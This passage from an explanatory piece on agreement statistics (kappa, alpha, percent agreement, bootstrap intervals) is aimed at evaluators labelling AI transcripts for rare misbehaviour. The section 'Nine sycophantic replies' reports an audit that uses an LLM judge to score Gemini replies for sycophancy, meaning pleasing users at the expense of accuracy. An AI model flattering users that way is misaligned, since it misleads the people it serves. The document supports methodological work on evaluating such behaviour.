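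The later rebuttals concentrate on the meaning of "reliability". Feng and Zhao complain that Krippendorff defined it in 2011 as the extent to which different people, methods or results arrive at the same interpretation, but in 2016 as the ability to rely on data. They wanted to know how consistently coders work, which they consider a question about agreement. *We Agreed to Measure Agreement* further argues that if reliability no longer means agreement, alpha can't serve as an indicator of agreement, although Krippendorff and others had long presented it as one.

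The charge of redefinition has some merit, but it doesn't settle which number an evaluator needs. In his ATLAS.ti guide, Krippendorff says that researchers infer reliability from the agreement of independent coders, so he still connects the two, though he asks for more than matching answers. Feng and Zhao also answer the point about variation by citing a 2013 study by Feng, which found high agreement with low alpha even when the data were adequate by Krippendorff's criteria. More data would therefore not always remove the conflict.

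They also object that alpha favors smaller samples because, all else equal, it falls as the sample grows. This is true, but the small-sample correction that causes it is rarely large enough to matter.

### Three hundred people judging bars

In 2022, Zhao, Feng and several colleagues published an experiment to find which index comes closest to the truth. More than 300 people in 53 cities in Asia, Europe and North America judged the lengths of bars online. The researchers had set the lengths, so they knew which answers were right. They grouped the ratings into 9,950 pairs and drew on these repeatedly to build 384 rating sessions of 100 pairs each.

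The sessions varied in the number of categories (two, four, six or eight), difficulty (eight levels) and skew (answers split 50–50, 75–25 or 99–1). In the hardest condition, the competing bars differed by a single pixel. Every combination occurred in four sessions. The sessions contained 38,400 pairs but only 9,950 originals, so each original appeared almost four times on average, which made the sessions less independent than their number suggests.

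The researchers measured chance agreement from wrong answers. They had chosen the bar lengths so that people would guess only between the two longest bars. If both raters guess, they match half the time, and half of those matches are wrong. Chance agreement should therefore be twice the share of pairs that agreed on a wrong answer. The researchers subtracted this from observed agreement and called the result true reliability. On average, observed agreement was 68.5%, chance agreement 13% and true reliability 55.5%.

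They then compared seven indices with true reliability, using a directional r-squared (the squared correlation with its sign kept) and the average error.

| Index | Directional r-squared | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.84 | 13 points too high |
| AC1 | 0.72 | 4 points too high |
| S | 0.69 | close to zero |
| Perreault and Leigh's index | 0.60 | 17 points too high |
| Scott's pi, Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha | 0.31 | 31 to 32 points too low |

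The average errors for AC1 and S look small partly because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. If we ignore the sign of the error, both were off by a little over nine points in a typical session, compared with 13 for percent agreement and about 32 for pi, kappa and alpha.

Skew had no detectable effect on true reliability, but pi, kappa and alpha fell from about 0.37 in the evenly split sessions to about 0.04 in the 99–1 sessions. Difficulty raised true chance agreement by nearly 36 points between the easiest and hardest conditions, but the chance estimates in pi, kappa and alpha tended to be lower when true chance agreement was higher.

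Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024) conclude from these results, in *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators*, that the backwards chance estimates alone should have disqualified pi, kappa and alpha. They also warn of an "evenness bias". If journals require an alpha of 0.80, or 0.667 for tentative acceptance, they argue, studies with evenly divided categories pass more easily, and the published record makes the world look more even than it is. They say some researchers had already begun to report only percent agreement and to cite the experiment as the reason. Their own advice is more cautious. They recommend choosing two or more indices whose flaws do the least harm in the situation at hand.

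The results depend heavily on how the experiment defined true reliability. The standard was percent agreement minus a fairly small quantity, so percent agreement had an advantage in the correlations from the start. The experiment also counted a match as chance agreement only when both raters guessed. If one rater knew the answer and the other guessed it correctly, the match counted as real.

The experiment assumes that an unsure rater is equally likely to pick either of two bars. If so, a pair in which at least one rater guesses will match half of the time, and lucky matches should be about as common as disagreements, which made up 31.5% of the pairs. Subtracting 31.5 points from the 68.5% agreement leaves a true reliability of 37%. By that standard, percent agreement was about 31 points too high, and pi, kappa and alpha were only about 13 points too low. Percent agreement would still have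 had the highest correlation with the new standard, but only because that standard is a straight-line function of percent agreement. In the evenly split sessions, the average of 0.37 for pi, kappa and alpha would have been almost exactly right.

The standard also omits the division by 1 − E that all the chance-corrected indices share. An index that used the true chance agreement of 13% would have given (0.685 − 0.13)/(1 − 0.13) = 0.64 for the average session. This would have been an overestimate of eight points by the experiment's standard.

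Kappa still collapses under extreme skew after the change of definition, since 0.04 is far below both 0.37 and 0.555. It is less clear whether the collapse is an error. In the 99–1 sessions, kappa's average chance agreement was 67.6%, which implies that roughly a fifth of the answers were in the rare category. Only 1% belonged there, so at least nineteen in twenty of those answers must have been wrong. The 0.04 would badly mislead an evaluator who wants to know how often raters match, but one who wants to trust the individual yeses would be right to treat it as a warning.

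The participants who judged the bars knew nothing about the skew and could not have worked it out, so they had no reason to prefer the common answer when unsure. Zhao and his colleagues acknowledge that raters in other tasks do have expectations, and suggest testing the effect. People who look for misbehaviour in AI transcripts usually expect to find little. If they say no whenever they are unsure, they will agree by luck more often than the participants did, and percent agreement could overstate reliability by more than 13 points. Zhao and his colleagues' rough suggestion of subtracting 15 points from percent agreement therefore has no clear basis for AI evaluations.

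The researchers called for replications and for experiments that might contradict their findings. A simulation published two years later addresses part of the question. It models guessing more explicitly but uses no human raters.

### Simulated raters and the choice of benchmark

Tian, Chinchilli and colleagues (2024), in *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions*, simulated two raters answering yes/no questions. A rater who was certain about an item was always right, and one who was uncertain was wrong with a probability between 10% and 50%. The raters could be uncertain about the same items and make the same mistakes, as people with similar training might. Earlier simulations had treated the raters as independent.

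The researchers defined a "true" chance-corrected agreement, K, as their benchmark. Agreement counts in full when both raters are certain, but only in part when at least one is uncertain, and that part grows with the correlation between the raters' correct answers. K doesn't depend on prevalence. For the two raters who each toss a coin on a fifth of the items, K is 0.64/0.82 = 0.78 if they guess independently. Their percent agreement is 0.82, while their kappa at a prevalence of 5% is 0.25.

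The researchers tested 562,500 combinations of settings, with 25 to 200 items and a prevalence of 10% to 90%, and generated 1,000 data sets for each. The median bias was −0.009 for AC1, −0.023 for Yule's Y (a coefficient based on the odds ratio), −0.038 for S, and between about −0.07 and −0.08 for Cohen's kappa, Scott's pi and several close relatives. The kappa family's bias was much larger at extreme prevalences than near 50%. Percent agreement was always above K.

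The results for good raters are the most relevant to expert evaluation. These raters were uncertain about 10% or 30% of the items and wrong on 10% or 20% of those. When prevalence was extreme, percent agreement was closer to K than the kappa family was. Tian and colleagues conclude that percent agreement can be a good choice if both raters are well qualified. They recommend AC1, Y or S if an evaluator knows little about the raters or the prevalence.

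This supports the case for percent agreement in one important situation, and it comes from researchers outside Zhao's group. But the result depends on K, and a benchmark that ignores prevalence will favour statistics that respond to it weakly or not at all. As a stand-in for the share of uncertain agreement that counts as real, the researchers used a correlation coefficient when one rater was uncertain and its square when both were, by analogy with regression. K also counts mistakes that two raters reliably share as true agreement, which could be a problem with LLM judges that share training data or a prompt. The lowest prevalence in the simulation was 10%, and AI evaluators often look for rarer behaviours.

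Different statistics have performed best in other simulations, largely because the benchmarks differed. Tian and colleagues describe a simulation by Gwet in which AC1 came closest to a "true" agreement calculated by treating all uncertain answers as random. Xu and Lorber ranked six statistics by three qualitative criteria and preferred one that is identical to S on yes/no data, with AC1 second. Grant, Button and Snook compared five indices with d-prime, a measure of how well raters distinguish true yeses from true noes, and recommended Cohen's kappa and the phi coefficient.

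## Agreeing often versus telling yes from no

Simulations favoured different statistics partly because researchers wanted to know different things about the raters. Some measured how often two raters give an item the same label, while others measured how well raters distinguish items that deserve a yes from those that deserve a no, which psychologists call discrimination. Raters who discriminate well and apply the same standard will agree often, but so can raters who discriminate badly if they share a habit of saying no.

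In medicine, de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, argue that doctors mostly care about matching labels. A doctor who has read an X-ray wants to know whether a colleague would reach the same diagnosis, and percent agreement gives the probability of that. They call it an absolute measure. Kappa is a relative measure, because it compares the raters' disagreement with the variation among the patients:

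reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

They give the example of scales with an error of half a kilogram. The error matters little for adults, who weigh from about 50 kg to more than 100 kg, but a lot for newborn babies, who weigh from about 1.5 to 5 kg. The scales are equally accurate for both groups but far less reliable for babies.

De Vet and colleagues take their main example from a study in which rheumatologists compared pairs of X-rays from 46 patients and judged whether joint damage had progressed. The rheumatologists knew which X-ray was older in only one of the two conditions. The study did not publish the full counts, so de Vet and colleagues made up tables that resemble its results.

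| Order of the X-rays | Both said yes | Only one said yes | Both said no | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 33 | 8 | 5 | 82.6% | 0.45 |
| Unknown | 13 | 8 | 25 | 82.6% | 0.63 |

The true prevalence was the same in both conditions because the patients were the same. The rheumatologists saw progression in 80% of patients when they knew the order and in 37% when they didn't, apparently because knowing the order led them to count smaller changes. Kappa differs between the conditions because the raters changed their standard for a yes, but a colleague would agree with a doctor equally often in both.

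However, De Vet and colleagues prefer to report agreement on yeses and on noes separately, rather than percent agreement alone. When the order was known, the rheumatologists agreed on 82.6% of patients, but that figure doesn't show that they agreed on "no progression" for only five patients and disagreed about eight. De Vet and colleagues also say that relative measures suit screening, which aims to find abnormal cases in a large population, and tests of whether raters can distinguish the categories of a new classification. An evaluator who uses a new rubric to search transcripts for rare misbehaviour is doing something close to both. The clinicians' argument applies to AI evaluation only if the evaluator is asking the kind of question clinicians ask, such as whether a second expert would have given a transcript the same label.

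### Two raters who make independent mistakes

A simple model shows how far apart agreement and discrimination can be. Let q be the prevalence. Each rater says yes to a true yes with probability s, the sensitivity, and no to a true no with probability c, the specificity. Both raters have the same s and c, and their mistakes are independent. On a true yes, they match if both are right, with probability s², or both are wrong, with probability (1 − s)². The same reasoning applies to true noes, so

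agreement = q[s² + (1 − s)²] + (1 − q)[c² + (1 − c)²]

The table gives the results for raters who correctly say no to 98% of true noes.

| True yeses each rater catches | Prevalence | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 95.8% | 0.00 |
| 50% | 5% | 93.8% | 0.26 |
| 95% | 5% | 95.8% | 0.66 |
| 50% | 50% | 73.0% | 0.30 |
| 95% | 50% | 93.3% | 0.87 |

At a prevalence of 5%, raters who miss half of the true yeses agree almost as often as raters who miss one in twenty. The gap is two percentage points, or less than one transcript in a set of forty. Sensitivity can't change overall agreement by more than 2.5 points, because true yeses are only 5% of the items and raters who catch half of them still match on half of them.

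Raw agreement is also the same for raters who catch 5% of true yeses as for raters who catch 95%, because two raters who both miss a case still give it the same label. Kappa is 0.00 for the first pair and 0.66 for the second. When yeses are rare, raw agreement therefore barely reflects missed positives, which are often the mistakes that worry safety evaluators most.

But kappa also changes with prevalence, even when the raters get no better or worse at the task. For the raters who catch 95% of true yeses, kappa rises from 0.66 to 0.87 when prevalence goes from 5% to 50%, while agreement falls slightly, from 95.8% to 93.3%.

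Raw agreement can depend more on prevalence than kappa does. The raters who catch half of the true yeses are far more accurate on noes, and as prevalence rises from 5% to 50%, their agreement falls from 93.8% to 73.0%, while their kappa rises only from 0.26 to 0.30. *Kappa and Rater Accuracy*, an article in a journal of psychological measurement, supports the view that raw agreement depends only on the raters, while kappa also depends on the data. It uses a probability model in which observed agreement depends only on rater accuracy and the number of categories. The same holds here if raters are equally accurate on yeses and noes, because when s equals c the formula reduces to s² + (1 − s)², whatever the prevalence.

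### Whether kappa should depend on prevalence

The statistician Werner Vach defended kappa in a 2005 paper called *The dependence of Cohen's kappa on the prevalence does not matter*. The model provides one reason to agree with him. If p is the yes rate, qs + (1 − q)(1 − c), then

kappa = q(1 − q)(s + c − 1)² / [p(1 − p)]

The denominator is the variance of one rater's labels, and the numerator is the part of that variance due to differences between true yeses and true noes. This is the reliability ratio from the example of the scales, so kappa falls when yeses are rare for the same reason that the scales are less reliable for babies. In this model, kappa is also the square of the correlation between one rater's labels and the truth. At a prevalence of 5%, that correlation is 0.81 for raters who catch 95% of true yeses and 0.51 for raters who catch half.

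Yes labels become less trustworthy as true cases become rarer. A yes from raters who catch 95% of true yeses is right 98% of the time at a prevalence of 50%, 71% at 5%, and 32% at 1%. Kappa falls from 0.87 to 0.66 to 0.30, while agreement rises slightly, from 93.3% to 95.8% to 96.0%. An evaluator who plans to act on individual yeses needs to know about this decline, and kappa reflects it.

Labelling errors also affect comparisons between groups. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient*, written for epidemiologists, examines how kappa relates to how much an odds ratio weakens when raters make the same errors in both groups. It concludes that in some circumstances kappa indicates validity as well as reliability. Suppose one AI model misleads users in 5% of transcripts and another does so in 15%, a true odds ratio of 3.4. A pair of raters who each catch 95% of true yeses would report an odds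 ratio of about 2.7, and a pair who each catch half would report about 2.2. Both pairs agree on more than 93% of the first model's transcripts, so it is hard to tell from raw agreement that the second pair shrinks the difference much more.

Kappa's dependence on prevalence does matter when someone carries a kappa from one data set to another. Suppose a developer tests an LLM judge against an equally accurate human on a set that is half yeses, gets a kappa of 0.87, and then uses the judge on logs in which 1% of the replies are true cases. The kappa on those logs would be about 0.30, and two thirds of the judge's yeses would be false alarms. Vach and Gerke, in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, note that prevalence affects kappa and AC1 in completely different ways, so replacing one with the other changes what is being measured.

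The model also assumes that s and c stay fixed when prevalence changes. Uebersax (1987), in *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement*, says that critics of kappa's dependence on base rates had relied on a very specific model of how people make diagnoses, which makes their criticisms hard to assess. He treats diagnosis as signal detection. In the usual version of that theory, the evidence for a yes varies in strength from item to item, and the rater says yes when it exceeds a threshold. Raters who expect few yeses may set a higher threshold, which catches fewer true cases but raises fewer false alarms.

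Changing the threshold for saying yes can have a large effect on agreement and kappa. At a prevalence of 5%, the raters in Gwet's calculation, who were right about 90% of true yeses and 90% of true noes, agreed on 82% of items and had a kappa of 0.25. Suppose the evidence follows the bell curves that signal detection theory usually assumes. If the same raters raised their threshold until they were right about 99% of true noes, they would catch 59% of true yeses. Their agreement would rise to 95.7% and their kappa to 0.43, although they would be no better at telling the two kinds of item apart. The stricter threshold may even be worse for someone who cares about missed cases.

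### The case for average pairwise agreement, premise by premise

The argument for reporting average pairwise agreement on small, skewed data goes like this:

1. The reader wants to know how often raters give the same label.
2. Kappa doesn't tell them that.
3. Kappa's correction for chance depends on very few yes ratings, so the result is unstable.
4. Therefore the evaluation should report the raw rate of agreement.

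We can test an agreement statistic on two pairs of useless raters. In the first pair, both raters always say no without reading anything, so they agree 100% of the time and their kappa is undefined. In the second pair, each rater independently says yes to a random 5% of items. They agree with probability 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, and in the long run their kappa is zero.

The figures of 100% and 90.5% correctly measure how often the labels match, even for these raters. That is useful to an evaluator who wants to know how many labels would change if one trained expert replaced another. But someone who reads that a model misled its users in none of the forty transcripts usually wants to know whether the raters would have noticed if it had. The always-no pair would not have, and their perfect agreement doesn't show this. The premise is therefore true of some readers but not others, and evaluators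 who rely on it have to state which question they are answering.

Kappa doesn't give the rate of matching labels. You couldn't work out 90.5% agreement from a kappa of zero without also knowing the yes rate. But you can't work out kappa from the raw rate alone either. At a prevalence of 5%, two raters who catch 90% of true yeses and correctly say no to 95.25% of true noes also agree 90.5% of the time, but their kappa is 0.42. Raw agreement can't distinguish this competent pair from the pair that answers at random, while kappa can, given enough data.

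Button, Snook and Grant (2020), in *Inter-Rater Agreement, Data Reliability, and The Crisis of Confidence in Psychological Research*, base their case against percent agreement on this weakness. They imagine two observers, Chris and Laura, who record whether each of 100 children cooperates in a playground. Each observer says yes to 80 children, and their answers match for 80 of the 100. Button and colleagues calculate that the observers' answers would have matched for 68 children if both had been blindfolded, and they call the remaining 12 points the true level of agreement. Kappa is 0.38, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.62, and they conclude that the observations are unreliable.

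They rightly point out that high agreement doesn't always come from skill. Observers may agree because they can recognise cooperation, but they say observers may also share assumptions about how common it is or match by luck. The always-no raters agree entirely through a shared assumption, and the random raters agree through a similar yes rate and luck.

But the blindfold calculation doesn't show that Chris and Laura lack skill. In another of the paper's examples, the observers say yes to half of the children and again agree on 80, which gives a kappa of 0.60. In the model above, observers who judge 88.7% of each kind of child correctly could produce both results. They would agree 80% of the time in either playground, and kappa would be lower in the first only because more of the children there cooperate. The 12 points are also hard to interpret, because even perfect observers would score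 only 32 in the first playground.

The premise that corrections are unstable also holds here. The always-no pair gives no yes ratings, so there is nothing to base a correction on. The random pair gives about four yeses between them on forty transcripts. If each says yes once, then, as with the two doctors, kappa is either 1 or slightly below zero, and an evaluator should not draw firm conclusions from it.

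Kappa's instability doesn't make the raw rate a better guide to whether raters can tell yes from no. The raw rate is steadier because it mostly reflects the many noes, which are weak evidence of whether raters can recognise a yes. With only four yeses, there is little evidence about yeses whichever statistic the evaluator reports. The third premise is a good reason to distrust kappa, but not to treat 95% agreement as proof of good labels.

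The conclusion therefore follows only if the question is how often the raters' labels match. Average pairwise agreement is the right statistic for that question, and a low or undefined kappa doesn't contradict it. To show that the raters noticed misbehaviour when it occurred, the evaluator needs other evidence, such as the raters' answers on transcripts with known misbehaviour or their written reasons for each answer. The raters' expertise is also some evidence, since good raters are unlikely to behave like either of the useless pairs, but it doesn't establish that they caught the cases in this data set.

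### Scoring the statistics against d-prime

If the question is about discrimination, signal detection theory offers a direct measure, d-prime:

d-prime = z(share of true yeses marked yes) − z(share of true noes marked yes)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, 1.64 for 95% and −2.05 for 2%. Raters who say no to 98% of true noes have a d-prime of 2.05 if they catch half of the true yeses and 3.70 if they catch 95%. D-prime doesn't depend on prevalence or, under the theory's usual assumptions, on the rater's threshold. The random raters have a d-prime of zero, and the always-no raters' d-prime is undefined because z has no finite value at 0%.

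In simulations published in 2017, Grant, Button and Snook tested how closely five agreement statistics tracked d-prime as prevalence and the raters' expertise and bias varied. As Tian and colleagues describe the method, each rater's simulated yes/no answers depended on the item's true state, which the rater could not see, and on the rater's expertise, attention and bias towards one answer. The phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two sets of yes/no labels, tracked d-prime best, followed by Cohen's kappa. Percent agreement, Scott's pi and AC1 had much lower correlations with d-prime.

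The table of raters above shows that percent agreement can rank worse raters higher in such a test. Raters who catch half of the true yeses agree 93.8% of the time at a prevalence of 5%, while raters who catch 95% agree only 93.3% of the time at a prevalence of 50%. Kappa ranks them correctly, at 0.26 and 0.87. But kappa can also fail to distinguish better raters from worse ones, since it is 0.30 both for the better raters at a prevalence of 1% and for the worse raters at 50%.

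The advantage of Cohen's kappa over Scott's pi must come from simulated pairs with different yes rates, because the two statistics are equal when the rates match. They are also nearly equal when yeses are rare and agreement is high, so for such data the simulations give no reason to prefer Cohen's kappa to pi, Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha.

Button and colleagues call d-prime a good proxy for objective reality. Their preference for phi and kappa is reasonable for researchers who want to rank pairs of raters by how well they tell yes from no across varied conditions. But that doesn't make kappa a better estimate of how often raters match, because d-prime doesn't measure that. And even if kappa correlates well with d-prime across thousands of simulated data sets, the kappa from a single set of forty transcripts may still be uninformative.

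The simulations also treated the raters as independent, a limitation that Tian and colleagues identify in this study and several others. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* likewise warns that errors in paired measurements may not be independent. Suppose, as an extreme case, that an evaluator runs the same LLM judge twice and gets identical answers, including at least one yes and one no. Agreement is 100% and kappa is 1 even if the judge misses half of the true yeses, because correcting for chance can't detect a mistake that both raters make.

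An evaluator needs labels treated as the truth to measure how well a rater tells yes from no. *A Tool for Agreement and Alignment Analysis in Binary Rating Tasks* (2026) introduces scindex, an R package that calculates Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa from the ratings but estimates signal detection measures only when true labels are available.

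## What few items and few raters do to each statistic

An evaluator who has only the ratings also needs to know how much each statistic would change if a few answers had been different. In the twenty-transcript example, all three raters said yes to one transcript. Suppose rater A rereads it and changes the answer to no, and rater B then does the same.

| Statistic | Original | After A's change | After B's change |
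|---|---|---|---|
| Average pairwise agreement | 0.933 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Mean of the Cohen's kappas | 0.577 | 0.173 | −0.053 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.564 | 0.196 | −0.053 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.571 | 0.210 | −0.035 |

A's change affects one answer in sixty, but it cuts Fleiss' kappa by almost two thirds. B's change doesn't affect agreement, because one yes and two noes produce as many mismatched pairs as two yeses and one no, but it still lowers kappa below zero.

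A single transcript can't move average pairwise agreement very far. With three raters, each transcript scores either 1 or 1/3, so changing one of N transcripts shifts the average by at most 2/(3N), which is 0.033 here. With two raters, the limit is 1/N. Kappa has no limit that shrinks this way as N grows.

### Yeses matter more than transcripts

Suppose the raters read another 180 transcripts and all say no to each one. Agreement rises from 0.933 to 0.993, and Fleiss' kappa rises slightly, from 0.564 to 0.597. If the transcript with a unanimous yes now gets a yes from only one rater, agreement falls to 0.990 and kappa to −0.005. Even with ten times as many transcripts, changing this one still moves kappa by 0.60, compared with 0.62 before. The extra noes divide both the disagreement d and the yes rate p by ten, so the ratio d/[2p(1 − p)] hardly changes.

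A standard error shows the same thing. Gwet (2018), in *An Evaluation of the Impact of Design on the Analysis*, approximates Fleiss' kappa as an average of one contribution per item:

contribution of item i = [(aᵢ − E) − 2(1 − kappa)(eᵢ − E)] / (1 − E)

Here aᵢ is the agreement on item i, and eᵢ is p times the item's share of yeses plus (1 − p) times its share of noes. The variance of kappa is the variance of these contributions divided by N. In the twenty-transcript example, each unanimous no contributes 0.60, the unanimous yes contributes 5.36, and each split transcript contributes −2.17, which gives a standard error of 0.32. The unanimous yes accounts for about 61% of the variance, the two split transcripts for 39%, and the seventeen unanimous noes together for less than 0.1%.

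Gwet also used an optimisation algorithm to search for the ratings that maximise this variance. For three raters and twenty items, the largest he found was 0.1001, which the twenty transcripts reach. With 100 items the maximum is still 0.0888, since a data set can grow to 100 items by adding eighty unanimous noes. With two raters and 100 items, the standard error can be 0.32, which gives a 95% margin of error of ±0.63. Gwet concludes that no design can guarantee a usable Fleiss' kappa in advance without special assumptions. These are worst cases, but evaluators who look for rare behaviour can easily get close to them.

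### Redrawing the twenty transcripts

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by treating the data set as a stand-in for the population it came from. A program draws twenty transcripts at random from the original twenty, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear several times and others not at all. Each transcript keeps its three answers. The program computes the statistic on the new set and repeats the process thousands of times. The simplest bootstrap interval is the range covering the middle 95% of the results.

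For the twenty transcripts, the probabilities are simple enough to work out exactly. A resample omits the unanimous yes with probability (19/20)²⁰, or 36%.

| Contents of the resample | Share of resamples | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| No yeses at all | 4% | undefined |
| Split transcripts but no unanimous yes | 32% | negative |
| The unanimous yes and at least one split transcript | 56% | below 1, almost always positive |
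| The unanimous yes and no split transcripts | 8% | exactly 1 |

The 95% interval for kappa runs from −0.07 to 1, so it covers almost every value anyone would expect. The interval for average pairwise agreement runs from 0.83 to 1.

The undefined resamples have to be handled somehow, and software often does this without the user's knowledge. R and the Python library NumPy both return "not a number" for zero divided by zero. R's quantile function then stops with an error unless the user has set it to discard such values. NumPy's percentile function returns "not a number" as the limit of the interval, while its nanpercentile function discards the undefined values and computes the limit from the rest.

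In this example the choice doesn't affect the interval, but it can. Suppose the raters had agreed on all twenty transcripts, with one unanimous yes and nineteen unanimous noes. Kappa would be 1, but 36% of the resamples would contain no yes, so kappa would be undefined for them. A program that discards them reports an interval from 1 to 1, which doesn't show that the result depends on one transcript. If the program instead records them as zero, the interval runs from 0 to 1, but its lower limit comes from the substituted zeros.

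### Nine sycophantic replies

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, shows the same problem in milder form. It used an LLM judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, to score 8,830 replies for sycophancy, the habit of pleasing users at the expense of accuracy. To check the judge, five people rated 73 of the replies, with about three raters per reply. Their consensus was that nine were sycophantic. The judge flagged six of those nine and none of the others.

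The judge and the consensus therefore agreed on 70 of 73 replies, or 95.9%, and Cohen's kappa was 0.78. Keough gives a 95% bootstrap interval for kappa of 0.42 to 1.00 and attributes its width to the small sample and the nine positives. The upper end is exactly 1 because nearly 5% of resamples leave out all three missed replies. The data are also compatible with kappa values below 0.5, so the 0.78 does not prove that the judge is good.

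An exact binomial interval for the raw agreement runs from 88% to 99%, but the share of sycophantic replies that the judge caught is much less certain. It caught six of nine, and the interval for that share runs from 30% to 93%. All of these intervals also treat the 73 replies as a random sample. Keough chose them mainly because the judge's repeated votes had varied, so neither statistic estimates agreement across all 8,830 replies.

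An earlier version of the audit reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 for its three main human annotators and cited it as confirmation that the concept was well defined. Keough has withdrawn the figure because he couldn't reproduce it from the released data. It seems to date from an early draft that used 18 replies and three annotators, after excluding a fourth who agreed with nobody. Dropping the rater who disagrees will raise any agreement statistic, and with so few replies, the remaining data can do little to reveal the problem.

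The replacement is a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.58 over nine of the ten pairs of raters. In the tenth pair, one rater gave the same label to all 18 replies that both had rated. That pair's kappa is undefined if the other rater also gave that label to all 18, and zero otherwise. Keough calls it undefined, but notes that his records had it as zero and that including the zero lowers the mean to 0.52. If the two raters disagreed on any of the 18 replies, 0.52 is the correct mean. The raters included Keough himself and three members of his family, so they were not independent of the study, and he treats their ratings only as a consistency check.

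### How uncertain raw agreement is

Two raters can agree on every item in a small sample and still disagree fairly often on other items. Suppose they agree on all of twenty randomly chosen transcripts. If they disagreed on 14% of all such transcripts, they would still agree on all twenty about 5% of the time, because 0.86²⁰ is 0.049. The one-sided 95% upper bound on their disagreement rate is therefore about 14%. The bound falls to 7% for forty transcripts and 3% for a hundred.

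The bootstrap misses this uncertainty completely, because when every item in the sample shows agreement, every resample does too, and the interval has no width. *Evaluation of Jackknife and Bootstrap for Defining Confidence Intervals*, a study of agreement between different groupings of the same items, describes the same problem in intervals calculated from a formula. If the sample shows perfect agreement, the interval runs from 1 to 1 and misses the true value unless that is also 1. The study found that bootstrap intervals, too, contained the true value less often when agreement was high.

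The raters split on two of the original twenty transcripts, which gives an exact binomial interval of 0.79 to 0.99 for average pairwise agreement. The bootstrap interval of 0.83 to 1 was somewhat optimistic. Intervals like these are narrower than kappa's, but they leave the rate of disagreement very uncertain, since it could be 1% of pairs or 21%.

Counting pairs of answers instead of transcripts makes agreement look more precise than it is. Twenty transcripts and three raters produce sixty pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because on a yes/no question a split transcript always has two mismatched pairs. Treating all sixty as independent gives a standard error of 0.032 for the agreement of 0.933, while using the variation between transcripts gives 0.046. If three raters are unanimous on all twenty transcripts, the 14% bound applies to the share of split transcripts. The bound on the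 share of mismatched pairs is two thirds of that, about 9%.

One practical advantage of raw agreement is that an evaluator can plan for a given precision. Gwet calculated how many items guarantee a margin of error of ten percentage points at 90% confidence, whatever the ratings. Two raters need 69 items, three need 31 and five need 25. For a margin of five points, three raters need 121 items. When raters agree on most items, the actual margin will usually be smaller.

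### Three raters make three pairs

Every rater in a group of three belongs to two of the three pairs. Suppose raters A and B say yes to the same transcript out of twenty and no to the rest, while C is more lenient and says yes to that transcript and four others. A and B agree 100% of the time, but each agrees with C only 80% of the time. Average pairwise agreement is 86.7%, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.35. Without C, agreement would be 100% and kappa would be 1. If there were five raters, with four in full agreement and one as lenient as C, the lenient rater would belong to four of the ten pairs, and average pairwise agreement would be 92%.

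How to interpret C's leniency depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude. Gwet distinguishes studies that concern only the participating raters from studies that treat them as a sample of possible raters. If A, B and C will do all the labelling, the only sampling uncertainty comes from the choice of transcripts. If the evaluator wants to say that trained experts in general agree 93% of the time, the choice of raters adds uncertainty too, because another three experts might have included two as lenient as C, or none.

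To allow for this, Gwet adds a second component to the variance. It comes from the jackknife, which recalculates the statistic with each rater left out in turn. In the original example, leaving out A or B gives an agreement of 0.95, and leaving out C gives 0.90. The second component is

[(R − 1)/R] × (sum of squared differences from the full result)

For three raters, the rater component is two thirds of 0.00167. Adding it raises the standard error of average pairwise agreement from 0.046 to 0.057, and that of Fleiss' kappa from 0.32 to 0.34. The rater component is a rough estimate because it rests on three numbers. Reading more transcripts would tell us more about A, B and C, but the sample would still include only three people. The same applies to a panel of three LLM judges if the conclusion is meant to cover other models or prompts.

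Some evaluators save time by giving each transcript to two raters picked at random from a larger pool, but this reduces precision. With a pool of three, Gwet's guaranteed margin of ten points for raw agreement requires 61 items instead of 31. The largest possible variance of Fleiss' kappa on twenty items rises from 0.100 to 0.294.

### Intervals that are too narrow

The standard error that many programs print for Fleiss' kappa is wrong for confidence intervals. Fleiss and two colleagues derived it in 1979 to test whether raters agree beyond chance, and it is valid only when there is no such agreement. Gwet found in 2020 that SPSS and the R package rel still used it. He simulated seven raters sorting items into five categories, with a true kappa of 0.56. The 95% intervals based on the 1979 formula contained the true value only 56% to 60% of the time. Those based on his own formula contained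 it 93% to 95% of the time, even for samples of ten items.

On yes/no data the 1979 variance reduces to 2/[N × R × (R − 1)], which doesn't depend on the yes rate. For the twenty transcripts it gives a standard error of 0.13 and an interval from 0.31 to 0.82, so kappa seems well above zero. Gwet's formula gives an interval from −0.06 to 1.18. The upper end is impossible because kappa can't exceed 1, but the width of the interval at least reflects how uncertain the estimate is.

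*Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) compared confidence intervals for Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha in 81 simulated settings, with 50, 100 or 200 items, three, five or ten raters, and two, three or five categories. The two statistics were almost identical, as the algebra implies. For both, bootstrap intervals that redraw whole items contained the true value close to 95% of the time, although they performed worse with three raters than with five or ten, and worse with fewer items. Intervals from the 1979 formula were too narrow in most settings, and increasing the sample to as many as 1,000 items did not fix this.

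Krippendorff's own bootstrap for alpha also did badly in the simulations that Zapf and colleagues ran with 100 items, where its 95% intervals typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time. It draws pairs of answers instead of whole items, and it recalculates the observed disagreement each time but keeps the expected disagreement fixed, even though that is one of the least certain quantities in the calculation when yeses are rare. Redrawing sixty separate pairs from the twenty transcripts and keeping the expected disagreement at 0.155 gives an interval for alpha of roughly 0.14 to 0.89, whereas redrawing whole transcripts gives an interval that includes zero.

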